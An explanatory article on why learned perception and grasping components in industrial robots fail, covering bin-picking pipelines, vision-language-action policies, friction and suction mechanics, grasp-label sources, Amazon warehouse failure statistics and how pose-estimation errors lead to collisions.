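# Why learned components in industrial robots fail unpredictably, and whether uncertainty estimates and explanations can prevent damage

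## Which parts of an industrial robot are learned?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm with a gripper or suction tool at its end, that handles parts, tools or goods in a factory or warehouse. The classic kind has no learned components. A technician moves the arm to a series of positions, the controller stores their coordinates, and the arm then repeats them. This works because people arrange the robot's surroundings to keep the stored coordinates correct, for example by using a fixture to hold each part in the same place. If a part lies two centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it, and anyone who can read the program can explain why.

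Many jobs don't allow such an arrangement. Brackets arrive loose in a bin, parcels arrive in a heap on a conveyor belt, and the robot has to find each object before it can pick it up. Engineers can write rules for this. For Amazon's Robin robots, which lift parcels off a belt and set them on small mobile robots, *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) lists several rules for choosing the next parcel, such as taking the highest, the largest, or the one least covered by others. Each rule fails on some piles. The highest parcel may be buried except for one corner, and the largest may have smaller parcels lying on it. Li and colleagues judged that writing further rules for every exception soon becomes unmanageable, so they trained a model on records of past picks. Such a model is a learned component, which is a part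 of the robot's software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules an engineer wrote.

Industrial robots differ in how much of their software is learned. In a modular system, several programs run in sequence, some learned and some conventional, and each passes its result to the next. In an end-to-end system, a single trained model turns camera images into motion commands.

### One pick in a modular system

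Bin picking, or taking loose parts out of a container, is a good example because published systems describe every hand-over between programs. In *Pickalo* (Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm with a two-finger gripper and a consumer-grade camera on its wrist empties a standard bin of small, shiny metal parts.

Ordinary code chooses the viewpoint. The camera then takes two images from slightly different positions, and how far each point shifts between them gives its distance. Shiny metal disrupts this calculation and leaves some points without a distance, so factories often buy expensive sensors that project light patterns onto the parts. Pickalo instead uses a neural network to turn the image pair into a depth map, an image in which every pixel holds a distance. All later steps in this system therefore rely on geometry that is partly the network's estimate.

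The robot next has to find the individual parts. Detection draws a box around each object, and segmentation marks the pixels that belong to it. Both are nearly always learned. Tarsi and colleagues train their segmentation network on about 1,000 artificial images per type of part. A program simulates copies of the part falling into a bin, then renders the images from the part's CAD model (its digital design drawing). *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from Mercedes-Benz and its partners, which gives each box a confidence score and drops every box that scores below a threshold.

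For each remaining part, the robot needs a pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation. A learned component estimates this too. Pickalo's pose network compares the image and depth map with the CAD model, and it needs no retraining when the part changes. The engineers added hand-written checks to the network's output. One rejects any pose that would place the part nearer to the camera than the surface in the depth map. These errors occurred when a part was buried and the network matched its sides to those of neighbouring parts. Another check compares estimates from successive views and treats two as the same object if they agree to within 10 degrees and 7.5 millimetres. The program averages matching estimates and releases a pose for grasping only after at least two sightings, one of them in the latest image. The Mercedes-Benz system also gives each pose a fitness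 score, which measures how well the CAD model, placed at the estimated pose, lines up with the measured 3D points.

Once the part's pose is known, software can choose where to grip using geometry alone. Before the robot starts work, Pickalo's software samples pairs of points on the CAD model where the surfaces face in opposite directions, so that two fingers can squeeze there, and discards pairs at which a finger would collide with the part. Each remaining candidate is a gripper pose relative to the part. At run time, the software combines it with the part's estimated pose to get a gripper pose in the room, so any error in that estimate carries over to the grasp.

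Engineers call this approach model-based because it depends on a model of the part. In the model-free alternative, a network proposes grasps directly from the 3D points, with no CAD model and no pose. Töper and colleagues use a network that takes in 2,048 points from the target area and 20,000 from its surroundings. For each target point, it outputs a gripper orientation, an opening width and a score between zero and one for the chance of success, although a score of 0.9 may not correspond to nine successes in ten. Because this method doesn't compute the part's pose, the robot can't set the part down in a particular orientation. Töper and colleagues combine the two approaches and use scores to switch between them. If the pose is reliable but the gripper can't reach any stored grasp, the network proposes new grasps on that part. If the pose scores badly, the network uses the points inside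 the detection box. If no part was detected, it uses whatever points remain in the bin.

By now there may be thousands of candidates, and testing them all would take too long, so the software ranks them first. Pickalo does it with a formula that an engineer wrote:

$$\text{score} = aV + bT + cC + dH$$

A grasp scores higher when the gripper comes down vertically (*V*), the wrist has to turn little (*T*), the pose estimate is more certain (*C*) and the part lies high in the pile (*H*). The weights *a* to *d* add up to one. Töper and colleagues also rank grasps by a weighted sum when the network explores new ones, but the network's own score has a weight of only 0.2. The other weights are for geometric measures, with 0.6 for how squarely the fingers meet the surfaces and 0.2 for how close the grip is to the centre of gravity.

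Robin uses a learned model to rank candidate picks. Each pick consists of a contact point, a tool orientation and a choice of which suction cups to switch on. For each candidate, the software computes features such as the parcel's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of active cups. A model trained on about 395,000 earlier picks converts these features into an estimated probability of success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the features leave out some things that matter, although the method assumes they are complete. For instance, the distribution of weight inside a parcel can't be seen from outside.

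In all of these systems, the collision check is conventional code, and it can reject even the highest-ranked grasp. Pickalo works down the list from the top. It first checks whether the gripper, at the grasp pose, would overlap with the bin, a known part or any other space that the depth map marks as occupied. For grasps that pass, a motion planner computes a path in and out. Along the path, the arm must still clear the bin and the table, but the fingers may brush against neighbouring parts. The search stops after the top 18% of the list, because a workable grasp, if one exists, is almost always found there. If none is found, the robot takes a new picture from another position. These geometric calculations are exact only for the scene as the networks have reconstructed it.

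The arm then follows the planned path in open loop, meaning that new images don't change the motion once it has begun. Meanwhile, the computer prepares the next pick. The only remaining feedback is the position and speed of the gripper's fingers. If these show that the part has slipped, the robot retracts and starts over. Otherwise it carries the part to the target bin and releases it. Roboticists call such measurements of the robot's own joints and gripper proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are.

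Pickalo thus uses no learned components after the pose estimate, only code that an engineer can read line by line. According to Tarsi and colleagues, one advantage of a modular design is that after a bad pick, someone can check the depth map, the mask, the pose and the chosen grasp in turn to find the step that went wrong.

### One model from image to motion

The core of an end-to-end system is a policy, a model that maps what the robot observes to its next motion, with no sequence of separate stages to inspect. The kind that has attracted the most attention is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction as input. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hochedel and Lalonde, 2026), training shapes perception, planning and control together, whereas engineers design them separately in the modular approach. Hochedel and Lalonde expect joint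 training to make robots easier to adapt to new tasks but their decision process harder to inspect.

*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) treats such a policy as a function with three inputs:

$$(m_1, m_2, \dots, m_N) = \pi(I, L, P)$$

Here *I* is the current camera image, *L* the instruction, and *P* the robot's proprioception over one or more recent steps, such as the pose of the gripper and whether it is open. The policy $\pi$ returns an action chunk, a short sequence of *N* future motions. In OpenVLA, a widely used open model that Hochedel and Lalonde tried on a real arm, each motion has seven components for position, orientation and the gripper. The original version generates these components one at a time, as a language model generates words. A later version outputs several complete motions at once, which the robot can carry out in open loop before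 the next image arrives. Longer chunks save computing time and make movement smoother, but the arm also moves further before the policy receives a new image.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, published by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi in July 2026, describes a current model with two parts. A vision-language model, the kind that answers questions about pictures, processes the camera images and the instruction. A second network combines the result with the robot's proprioception to produce the action chunk. It starts with random numbers and corrects them in five steps until they form a motion, so two runs on the same image can produce somewhat different motions. For the arms, each action is a target pose for the gripper relative to its current pose, which a conventional controller converts into joint movements. The model does not have to produce the object's pose, a list of grasps or the result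 of a collision check at any stage.

Recorded examples replace the engineers' rules. Xiaomi first trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation that people had recorded with hand-held grippers in homes, offices, shops and industrial sites. It then used about 10,000 more hours, most of them from real robots, to adapt the model to robot arms and to the kind of instructions people give. In both stages, training adjusted the model to bring its output closer to the recorded motion.

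A VLA model has now been tried on a job close to the one for which Töper and colleagues built their modular system. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that humanoid robots in two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, have picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needs. One of the sites is Sindelfingen, where Töper works. The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts the robots made or how long they took. A VLA model, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as the company's most capable, moved the arms and hands, while another model kept track of the overall workflow. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, by Hansen and Xu, describes the same division of labour, in which a reasoning model plans the steps and a VLA model carries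 out the movement. This brings back separate modules, though both are now learned.

### Training data and unfamiliar conditions

A learned component is dependable only to the extent that its working conditions match its training data, the examples it learned from. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Bin-picking systems trained on artificial images face one from the start, because real bins have reflections, dirt and lighting that the renderer may not reproduce, and Töper and colleagues note that this can increase errors. A robot's own picking rules can also cause a shift. Robin's older rules favoured the centre of each parcel, so most of the recorded picks were central, and a model trained on them had few relevant examples when an obstacle forced the robot to pick near an edge. Li and colleagues replaced about 41,000 of the training examples with picks at more varied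 positions, and the model then ranked off-centre picks better. They also report that newer training data improved the ranking. This could be because parcels and equipment gradually change, but the older data set was also much smaller (230,000 picks against 395,000), so age may not be the whole explanation.

An out-of-distribution input is a single case unlike those in the training data, for example a sheet of cardboard left in a bin of brackets. The last fallback of the Mercedes-Benz system assumes that everything in the bin is the target part, and Töper and colleagues advise switching it off where packaging or foreign objects are likely. The reason is that the network returns an orientation, a width and a score for every target point, whatever object the point belongs to. A policy likewise returns an action chunk for any image. Neither has an output that means "unfamiliar", and methods for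 adding one are a separate research field.

Conditions can also be partly unfamiliar. When Xiaomi tested its model in new surroundings, the rooms and the individual objects were new, but the tasks, such as putting away shoes, had all occurred in training. Robot researchers count such tests in rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. Xiaomi ran 2,500 of them for one simulated benchmark. An attempt in Pickalo involves one decision and one planned movement, whereas a policy's rollout consists of many action chunks. Each chunk changes the scene in the next image, so a rollout may begin in familiar conditions and end in unfamiliar ones.

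### Task failure and harm

Robotics papers mostly count task failures, in which the robot does not do its job. These failures don't always harm people, goods or equipment, and harm can also occur when the task succeeds. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways for Robin to fail. In a planning failure, the software finds no feasible pick, so the arm leaves the parcel where it is and nothing breaks. In a holding failure, the robot drops the parcel, which could ruin a vase but not a pillow. In a multi-pick failure, it lifts two parcels together, possibly without damaging either. Whether a stray movement injures anyone depends largely on factors outside the pick, such as the arm's speed and whether a fence keeps people away.

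A grasp that counts as a success can also cause damage. Tarsi and colleagues count a grasp as successful if the part leaves the first bin safely and lands in the second, regardless of its final pose, and they accept that the fingers will sometimes touch neighbouring parts on the way. That is reasonable for rough metal pieces, but with painted panels the same pick might leave a scratch and still count as a success. The Mercedes-Benz system evaluates its own attempts by measuring how far the gripper has closed, which shows whether the part slipped out but not the condition of the part or of anything the gripper touched.

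## How do learned grasps fail?

A robot can find a part, estimate its pose correctly and still drop it. Whether the part stays in the gripper depends on a few forces, and a camera image doesn't show all the quantities that determine them.

### What holds an object in a gripper

A fingertip exerts a normal force, which presses straight into an object's surface, and friction, which acts along the surface. Friction can't exceed the normal force times the coefficient of friction, *μ*, which depends on both materials and on anything between them, such as oil or dust. All the forces that a fingertip can exert without slipping therefore form a cone, called the friction cone, around the straight-in direction. The sides of the cone lean 27 degrees away from that direction when *μ* = 0.5, but only 11 degrees when *μ* = 0.2.

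A two-finger gripper needs opposing contacts, meaning the line between the fingertips, along which they push, must lie inside both friction cones. If the line falls outside either cone, the part slips out sideways, and squeezing harder doesn't help.

Even between well-placed fingers, friction has to carry the weight. Suppose the fingers close horizontally on a part of mass *m*, each pressing with force *F*, and the arm accelerates upward at *a*. Together the fingertips can supply a friction force of at most 2*μF*, so the part stays put only if

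$$2\mu F \ge m(g + a)$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a 0.5 kg part accelerated at 5 m/s², the right-hand side is 7.4 newtons. A grip force of 7.4 N is then enough if *μ* is 0.5, but the fingers have to press with 18.5 N if *μ* is 0.2. A gripper set to 10 N would hold a dry part and might drop an oily one that looks almost the same. The acceleration matters as well. With *μ* = 0.5, about 5 N will hold this part still, so it can hang safely in the gripper and then slip when the arm speeds up.

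An object's weight acts at its centre of mass, so gripping it to one side of that point creates a torque that tends to swing the object down around the fingertips. Gripping the same part 5 cm off centre produces a torque of about 0.25 newton-metres. Friction across two small contact patches has to resist this torque as well as the weight, so the fingers must squeeze harder. *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips* (2025) compares grips 10, 15 and 20 mm from the centre of mass and finds that the required force rises notably with distance. The required force can exceed what the gripper can deliver if the grip is far enough off centre.

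Suction cups rely on a seal. A pump removes air from under the cup, and the outside air presses the object against it with a force equal to the pressure difference times the cup's area. For a cup 15 mm across and a pressure difference of 60 kilopascals, that is about 10.6 N, enough to hold one kilogram at rest. If air leaks in, the force disappears. In *A Real-World Grasping-in-Clutter Performance Evaluation Benchmark for Robotic Food Waste Sorting* (2026), a suction gripper scored zero on plastic bags and mesh bags, even when each lay alone in front of the robot, because it could not form a stable seal. Torque can also break a good seal. *Training-free Suction Grasp Detection for Deformed Aseptic Cartons Using Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a large carton that a 15 mm cup sealed to properly, but whose weight twisted the cup off during the lift.

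### What a camera image leaves out

To apply the inequality above, a robot needs the object's mass and its friction against the gripper. Researchers have trained networks to estimate both from a photograph. *PhysVGGT* (Paul, Wu et al., 2026) halved the friction error of earlier methods on a small benchmark of real objects, but its estimates are still off by 0.10 on average. An error of that size is enough to make the robot drop the part in the example. If the software estimates *μ* as 0.3 when it is really 0.2, it will set a grip force of 12.3 N, but the part needs 18.5 N. The mass estimates, tested on 100 household products, are typically off by a factor of about 1.8.

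More training images may not fix this, because the friction values in the training set were based only on each object's material. A vision-language model identified the material, and a table of engineering data supplied the coefficient. The network therefore learns a typical value for steel or cardboard, which doesn't account for oil on a particular bracket. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that appearance can mislead and suggest adding senses other than vision.

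Weight distribution is no easier to estimate. *Foundation Model-Driven Grasping of Unknown Objects via Center of Gravity Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a hammer, which people hold near the head because they know that metal is heavier than wood. The method tries to give robots similar background knowledge. That could work for a hammer, whose head is visible, but a robot can't see what is inside a sealed parcel.

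Touch provides better information. *ViTacPhys* (2026) combines vision with touch and assigns new objects from familiar categories to the right friction class 97.5% of the time and the right mass class 87.5% of the time. With very few training objects, the figures fall to 57% and 49%. The robot also gets this information only after touching or lifting the object. In *Learning to Double Guess* (2025), a robot estimates the centre of mass from two successive grasps, but the method has trouble with large slips when the object is heavy or the grip is far off centre, which is when an estimate would be most useful.

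A network that scores grasps from images thus has to average over everything it can't observe. Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, make this explicit in their definition of a grasp's quality:

$$Q(u, y) = \mathbb{E}[S \mid u, y]$$

Here *u* is the grasp, *y* is a depth image, and *S* is 1 if the grasp holds and 0 if it fails. The score is the average of *S* over all the situations that could have produced the same image. Suppose that of every 100 closed boxes that look the same, 90 are light enough to hold and ten contain something too heavy. A perfect network gives each box a score of 0.9. This is correct for the boxes as a group, but the robot drops the heavy ones, which had the same score as the light ones.

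### Where grasp networks get their labels

A network is trained on example grasps labeled as good or bad. The labels can come from simulation, people or real attempts, and their source determines what the network's scores mean.

Simulation can produce millions of examples with little effort. Mahler and colleagues placed 1,500 3D object models on a virtual table and generated 6.7 million examples, each pairing a depth image with a grasp. For each grasp, a program randomly varied the object's pose, the gripper's pose and the friction, then calculated how well the grasp would resist a disturbance on average. A grasp counted as good if this average passed a threshold and the gripper touched neither the table nor the object as it approached. About 21% of the grasps met both conditions.

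The physics behind these labels is simplified. Every object has a mass of 1 kg, concentrated at the centre of its bounding box, so a simulated hammer balances halfway along its length. The friction coefficients cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a value of 0.2 or lower comes up about once in 700 draws, and the training data include almost no slippery objects.

It still worked well on a real robot, which held 40 of 50 grasps on ten new household objects. All 29 grasps it had scored above 50% succeeded. But the robot had silicone fingertips and could lift no more than 0.25 kg, a quarter of the assumed mass, so these trials hardly tested the assumptions about weight and friction. Harder tests do expose errors in such assumptions. In *SynManDex* (2026), some curved or slippery objects pass the calculated stability score but then slip as the hand closes or lifts. *Blind Dexterous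 Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026) describes a policy that finds and grasps objects by touch alone. The policy failed in 73 of 100 real attempts. In 35 of those the object slipped out during the lift, and another 23 ended in an emergency stop when the hand reached a safety limit. These slips seem to depend more on small errors in friction, softness and contact location than on the choice of learning method.

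Human annotators can label photographs of real objects, with real clutter and lighting. The Cornell Grasping Dataset, a standard collection of this kind, has 8,019 examples. When Mahler and colleagues trained their network on it, the network matched the human labels 93% of the time. That figure measures agreement with people looking at photographs. An annotator can't feel a box's weight through a photograph either, so these labels have the same problem they are supposed to solve.

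Real grasp attempts include the true friction and weight, and each seems to be worth far more for training than a simulated example. Mahler and colleagues trained one network on just 400 real grasps of eight test objects and another on 189,000 simulated examples of the same objects. The networks succeeded 80% and 83% of the time, respectively, too close to separate with 80 trials each. But simulation can supply many more examples, and a network first trained on all 6.7 million simulated examples reached 93%. Collecting real attempts on that scale is slow. An earlier project needed up to 14 robots and two months to record 800,000.

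A warehouse fleet produces such records as a by-product, but they are incomplete. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a working robot can try only one or a few picks per scene, so nobody learns how the alternatives would have turned out. The recorded outcome may also have a cause outside the data. At Amazon, Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of Robin's failed picks to factors such as worn suction cups, which their model had no information about, so it could not distinguish a good pick made with a worn cup from a bad pick. *GraspFactory* (2025) tested 720 grasps on eight real parts and found it hard to tell whether a failure came from the grasp or from the pose estimate.

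### How often grasps fail now

Success rates vary widely by task, so a single figure means little unless the task is known. A robot rarely fails when it handles one known part at a time. Tarsi and colleagues report success on 98.8% of attempts for a square part with good surfaces for the fingers to hold, and on 96.1% for a heavier part with a complicated shape, where some grasps leave little contact area.

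Varied objects are much harder to grasp. *GraspBench* (2026) ran six published grasp generators through the same 540 simulated scenarios. The best succeeded in 73% of them and the worst in 33%. One generator proposed no grasp in 148 scenarios, a harmless kind of failure. *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* (2026) describes the system that came second in a 2025 robot-grasping competition, where the task was to take objects out of a cluttered bin in a set order. In the laboratory, the system retrieved 68% of the objects within the time limit.

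The causes of failed grasps vary less than the failure rates. *Anchoring Attention in Clutter* (2026) classifies every failed grasp of a VLA model that picks objects from a pile with a robotic hand. In 39% of failures, the hand touched the right object, which then slipped during the lift because it was smooth or some fingers hadn't closed properly. In 36%, the hand reached for the seam between two touching objects and picked up both or neither. In 21%, it closed at the wrong height, above the object or against the floor of the bin. The few remaining failures came from moving on to the next object too early or too late. A wrong height is a position error, but slips and seam grasps happen even when the robot has identified the right object.

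### Failure types in Amazon's warehouses

Robin's planning, holding and multi-pick failures each arise at a different point in the process.

*Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) explains how planning can fail even when a workable pick exists. To save time, the software fits an ellipse to each parcel's outline and looks up a short list of suction-cup arrangements that suit an ellipse of that size. If every arrangement on the list would cause a collision or is out of reach, and the few random replacements fail too, the software runs out of options and planning fails.

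Holding failures follow from the mechanics above. Their best predictors include how flat the parcel's surface is and how squarely the cups meet it, both of which probably affect the seal. The parcel's height also matters, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because tall parcels pull sideways on the cups when the arm moves. In a fleet-wide experiment with more than a million picks per method, always taking the highest parcel first led to 24% more failures than using a learned ranking. A parcel that sticks up from the pile is easy to reach but may be unstable.

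Multi-pick failures often begin with segmentation. If the network draws one outline around two objects, the robot may place its cups across both. The opposite error, splitting one object into several, leads to badly placed grasps that drop or damage the object. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of a standard segmentation network on Amazon's storage containers. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 0.95 with up to five objects in the container and 0.38 with more than 26. Newer networks may do better, but crowded containers will probably remain difficult.

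Unpackaged goods are harder to pick than parcels, which are fairly uniform. Among the difficult items, Wang and colleagues list heavy boxes, soft toys and plastic bags that change shape, transparent containers, and round or irregular items such as bottles and rolls of tape. Some products combine several of these difficulties, such as a clear, uneven and possibly heavy box with glasses inside. A badly chosen pick can also damage goods such as the glasses or a book, and a box of small items can come open.

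### Why some failures cost more than others

If a pick fails and the item stays where it was, the robot tries again and loses a few seconds. An item that falls on the floor, which Amazon calls "amnesty", is a bigger problem because it may block the robot or its neighbours, and a person may have to fetch it. When Robin lifts two parcels at once, both can end up on the same mobile robot and travel to the destination of only one, so the error is discovered later and somewhere else. Damaged goods have to be removed and replaced.

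Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, show how often each outcome occurs in a related job, in which Amazon robots push items into crowded fabric shelves. Human observers checked 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.86% |
| Item not stored, but still safely in the gripper | 9.31% |
| Item fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Item damaged | 0.24% |
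| Other defects, such as an item sticking out of the shelf | 0.82% |

The most common failure is also the least serious, as it only wastes time. Damage is the rarest, but Hudson and colleagues warn that the system is commercially viable only if the damage rate stays very low. The categories are linked, as more than a quarter of the damage happened when items hit the floor.

Another tenth of the damage came from the gripper crushing light boxes. The force inequality gives the minimum grip force, and the strength of the packaging sets the maximum. A robot that doesn't know an item's weight or friction can squeeze harder to guard against slipping, but it may then crush an item that a gentler grip would have held. Hudson and colleagues think that adjusting the force to each item's weight would prevent most of this damage, although their weight records are only approximate.

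Because of these differences, the pick with the highest chance of success isn't always the best choice. Suppose a second attempt takes ten seconds and clearing the floor takes five minutes. A pick that fails 5% of the time and leaves the item in place adds half a second on average, while one that fails 3% of the time but drops the item on the floor whenever it fails adds nine seconds. A model that predicts only success or failure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

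*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of robot picking so far, and it illustrates the problem. The team used Robin's existing success model to train a second model that improves each candidate pick before the robot carries it out. They took 1,000 real picks, shifted and rotated each one at random, and had the success model score every version. The new model learned which way to move a pick to raise its score, and it can repeat the adjustment several times. In one example, it moved the suction cups off a shipping label that they might have torn away. In another, it found a position where three cups fitted on the parcel instead of two.

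The test covered two million picks in workcells that resemble those in Amazon's warehouses, half of them with the new model. Missed picks, in which the parcel didn't reach the mobile robot, fell by about 20%, from 2.23% to 1.80%. The share of scenes without any feasible pick stayed at about 4.5%, so this failure remained much more common than missed picks. Double picks rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%. Li and colleagues suggest that a firmer hold makes it easier to lift a second parcel by accident.

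Per million picks, that is about 4,300 fewer misses and 500 more double picks. The change is worthwhile unless a double pick is more than eight or nine times as bad as a miss, which is conceivable if most misses only require another try. Missed picks were the only failures the success model had learned from, so the optimiser did not penalise taking two parcels at once. In a smaller trial with a different success model, Wang and colleagues estimated from 17,000 picks of individual items that failed picks could fall by 38% and drops on the floor by 41%, but double picks by only 2%.

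## How does a wrong estimate of an object's position end in a collision?

If the software has a part's position wrong, the gripper's fingers may come down on top of the part, on its neighbour or on the wall of the bin. An error of a few millimetres or degrees can be enough, and it often arises before the arm moves. When a part slips, by contrast, the gripper has usually reached the right place but failed to hold on.

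### How software computes a pose

Most current methods find the part in a flat image first and then work out its pose in space. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree et al., 2025) describes a winning method from a long-running competition, the Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation (BOP). The "6D" refers to the six numbers in a pose. Segmentation networks pick out the part, and the program uses the depth image to convert each of the part's pixels into a 3D point. Other networks describe each point's appearance and the shape of the surface around it. The program describes points on the CAD model in the same way, then pairs measured points with model points that have similar descriptions.

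Some of these pairs are wrong, so the program picks a few at random, computes the pose that would align them, and counts how many other pairs agree with that pose. It repeats this many times and keeps the pose with the most agreement. A final step, iterative closest point (ICP), gradually moves the model closer to the measured points. ICP only improves the fit near its starting pose, so it can't correct an estimate that has the part back to front.

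The result is a pose relative to the camera, but the arm needs one relative to its own base. The software multiplies two transformations to get it:

$$T_{\text{base, part}} = T_{\text{base, camera}} \; T_{\text{camera, part}}$$

Engineers measure the first factor, the camera's own pose, in a procedure called hand-eye calibration. An error in either factor sends the gripper to the wrong place.

### Where errors enter

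Shiny metal, glass and clear plastic leave holes or false distances in the depth image. Tarsi and colleagues ran Pickalo with the camera's raw depth and then with the network that improves it. In five-minute runs, the success rate was 96.9% with raw depth and 97.7% with the network. In 30-minute runs, the rates were 88.5% and 96.3%. They attribute the difference to holes in the raw depth, which caused missed parts, inaccurate poses and wrong collision checks.

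Without a depth measurement, the least accurate part of a position estimate is the distance from the camera. *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (Joyce, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested five published networks that work from a single colour image. At least 80% of the position error lay along the camera's line of sight, so when the camera looks down into a bin, most of the error is in height.

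When a part lies under others, the camera sees only a few patches of its surface, and several poses may fit them. More viewpoints help. When Tarsi and colleagues switched off the step that combines sightings over time, Pickalo's success rate in 30-minute runs fell from 96.3% to 84.2%. *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's software missed some parts completely from one viewpoint but detected them easily from another.

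A part that is almost symmetric, such as a bracket with a small tab at one end, can cause a collision if another part covers the tab. Two opposite poses then fit the image equally well, and if the system selects the wrong one, the robot moves a gripper finger to where the tab is. Exact symmetry is harmless because the same grasp works in every pose that looks the same, as with a plain cylinder turned about its axis.

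A camera calibration error affects the estimated position of every part. *IndustryShapes* (Sapoutzoglou, Vaggelis and colleagues, 2026) gives 400 to 800 mm as the usual distance between camera and object on assembly lines. At 600 mm, an error of half a degree in the camera's orientation shifts each estimated position by about 5 mm. With a fixed camera, the shift is the same in every image of the part, so averaging over more images doesn't remove it.

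Errors can also enter before pose estimation begins. A bounding box that cuts off half the part or includes a neighbouring one passes the wrong points to the next step. Farhad, Abuibaid and colleagues (2025) built a robot that hands tools to people. In *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria*, they consider wrong boxes and missed objects more likely to cause catastrophic failures than wrong labels. When their network mistook a knife for a file, the grasp software still worked on the right object.

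Nguyen and colleagues call this first step the main bottleneck for objects the networks were not trained on. The best detector for such objects scored 52 out of 100 on BOP's standard images, compared with 80 for the best detector of familiar objects. For new industrial parts, BOP lists a November 2025 entry at 58. Small parts are easy to miss. Huang and colleagues raised their detector's score from 67 to 81, mainly by running it again on four overlapping sections of each image.

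### From degrees to millimetres

Suppose a bracket 400 mm long lies flat in a bin. The software has the position of its centre exactly right but its orientation wrong by 3 degrees. A point at distance *r* from the centre is then off by

$$s = 2r \sin(\theta/2)$$

where *θ* is the rotation error. At the end of the bracket, 200 mm from the centre, this comes to 10.5 mm.

Suppose the bracket is 50 mm wide and the gripper opens to 60 mm, which leaves 5 mm on each side. If the robot grips the bracket at its centre, nothing goes wrong. If it grips the end, one finger comes down on the bracket instead of beside it. Closing fingers push a part towards the middle, which corrects smaller errors, but only if both fingers fit beside the part. At the end of this bracket, they fit only if the angle is off by less than about 1.4 degrees. If the position is also off by 3 mm in the same direction, only 2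 mm of clearance remains and the limit drops to 0.6 degrees. Opening the gripper wider would help, but in a full bin the fingers may then hit neighbouring parts.

If the 3-degree error is a tilt, one end of the bracket is 10 mm higher or lower than expected. The fingertips may strike it early or reach past it to the floor. Farhad and colleagues warn that even a small inaccuracy when picking flat tools off a table can make the robot hit the table and damage its arm.

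### What pose benchmarks measure

BOP (2025) added three sets of images of cluttered industrial parts, taken with the kinds of sensors that factories use. A method's score, from 0 to 1, rises as it finds more of the parts and estimates their positions within certain tolerances. The table gives the best results overall, and the best at one second or less per image, from two BOP leaderboards. One covers parts that the networks have trained on, and the other covers new parts, for which the software gets a CAD model and five minutes to prepare.

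| Parts | Viewpoints | Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Several | 0.881 | 31 |
| New | One | 0.714 | 89 |
| New, fast methods | One | 0.610 | 1.0 |
| Trained on | Several | 0.841 | 375 |
| Trained on | One | 0.770 | 88 |
| Trained on, fast methods | One | 0.702 | 0.9 |

Pickalo makes about 600 picks an hour, or one every six seconds, so the top entries would be far too slow for it. The leading method uses several ordinary images and no depth measurements, which suggests that extra viewpoints can make up for a missing depth sensor. But they don't always help: with more views, one method's score rose from 0.608 to 0.926 on one of the three image sets and stayed at 0.744 on another.

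Accuracy is still improving. *OV-PEAR* (2026), published in October, beats the strongest method in its comparison by 0.03 to 0.13 on the same three sets, using one viewpoint and a related score. According to the R6D workshop (2026), this year's competition is instead about finding objects from a description in words.

Even a high BOP score doesn't guarantee that pose estimates are accurate enough for 5 mm of clearance. BOP's *Tasks* page defines the two errors used to calculate the scores. The first is the farthest that any point on the part's surface lies from its true position, after allowing for symmetry. The second is the largest such shift in the image, in pixels. *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization* (2020) sets ten tolerances for the surface distance, from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter, and the 2024 edition kept them. For the 400 mm bracket, the strictest tolerance is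 20 mm, so the pose that sends a finger into the metal counts as correct at all ten.

In Huang and colleagues' competition, the organisers set tolerances of 2 to 20 mm regardless of the part's size. Two methods that scored 0.886 and 0.855 under BOP's rules scored only 0.568 and 0.581 with these tolerances, which reversed their ranking.

The pixel error has a different weakness, because an object's image hardly changes when the object moves directly away from the camera. Joyce and colleagues used estimated poses to guide simulated grasps of several objects, including a toy ape. Two networks had similar median pixel errors on the toy, 6.4 and 5.0, but median position errors of 25 and 8 mm. A hand with fingers that adapt to an object's shape lifted the toy in 39% of attempts with the first network's estimates and 83% with the second's.

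Average and median errors also don't show how large the worst errors are. On a mustard bottle, one network had a median position error of 3.7 mm and another 4.6 mm, with nearly equal rotation errors. In simulation, a two-finger gripper succeeded 55% of the time with the first network and 91% with the second, even though the first had the smaller median error. A likely reason is that one in ten of the first network's estimates was off by more than 11 mm, compared with 7.7 mm for the second. These networks are a few years old and didn't use depth images, so current systems should make smaller errors. Each object in the simulation stood alone, which made the test easier because the gripper had no neighbouring objects to hit.

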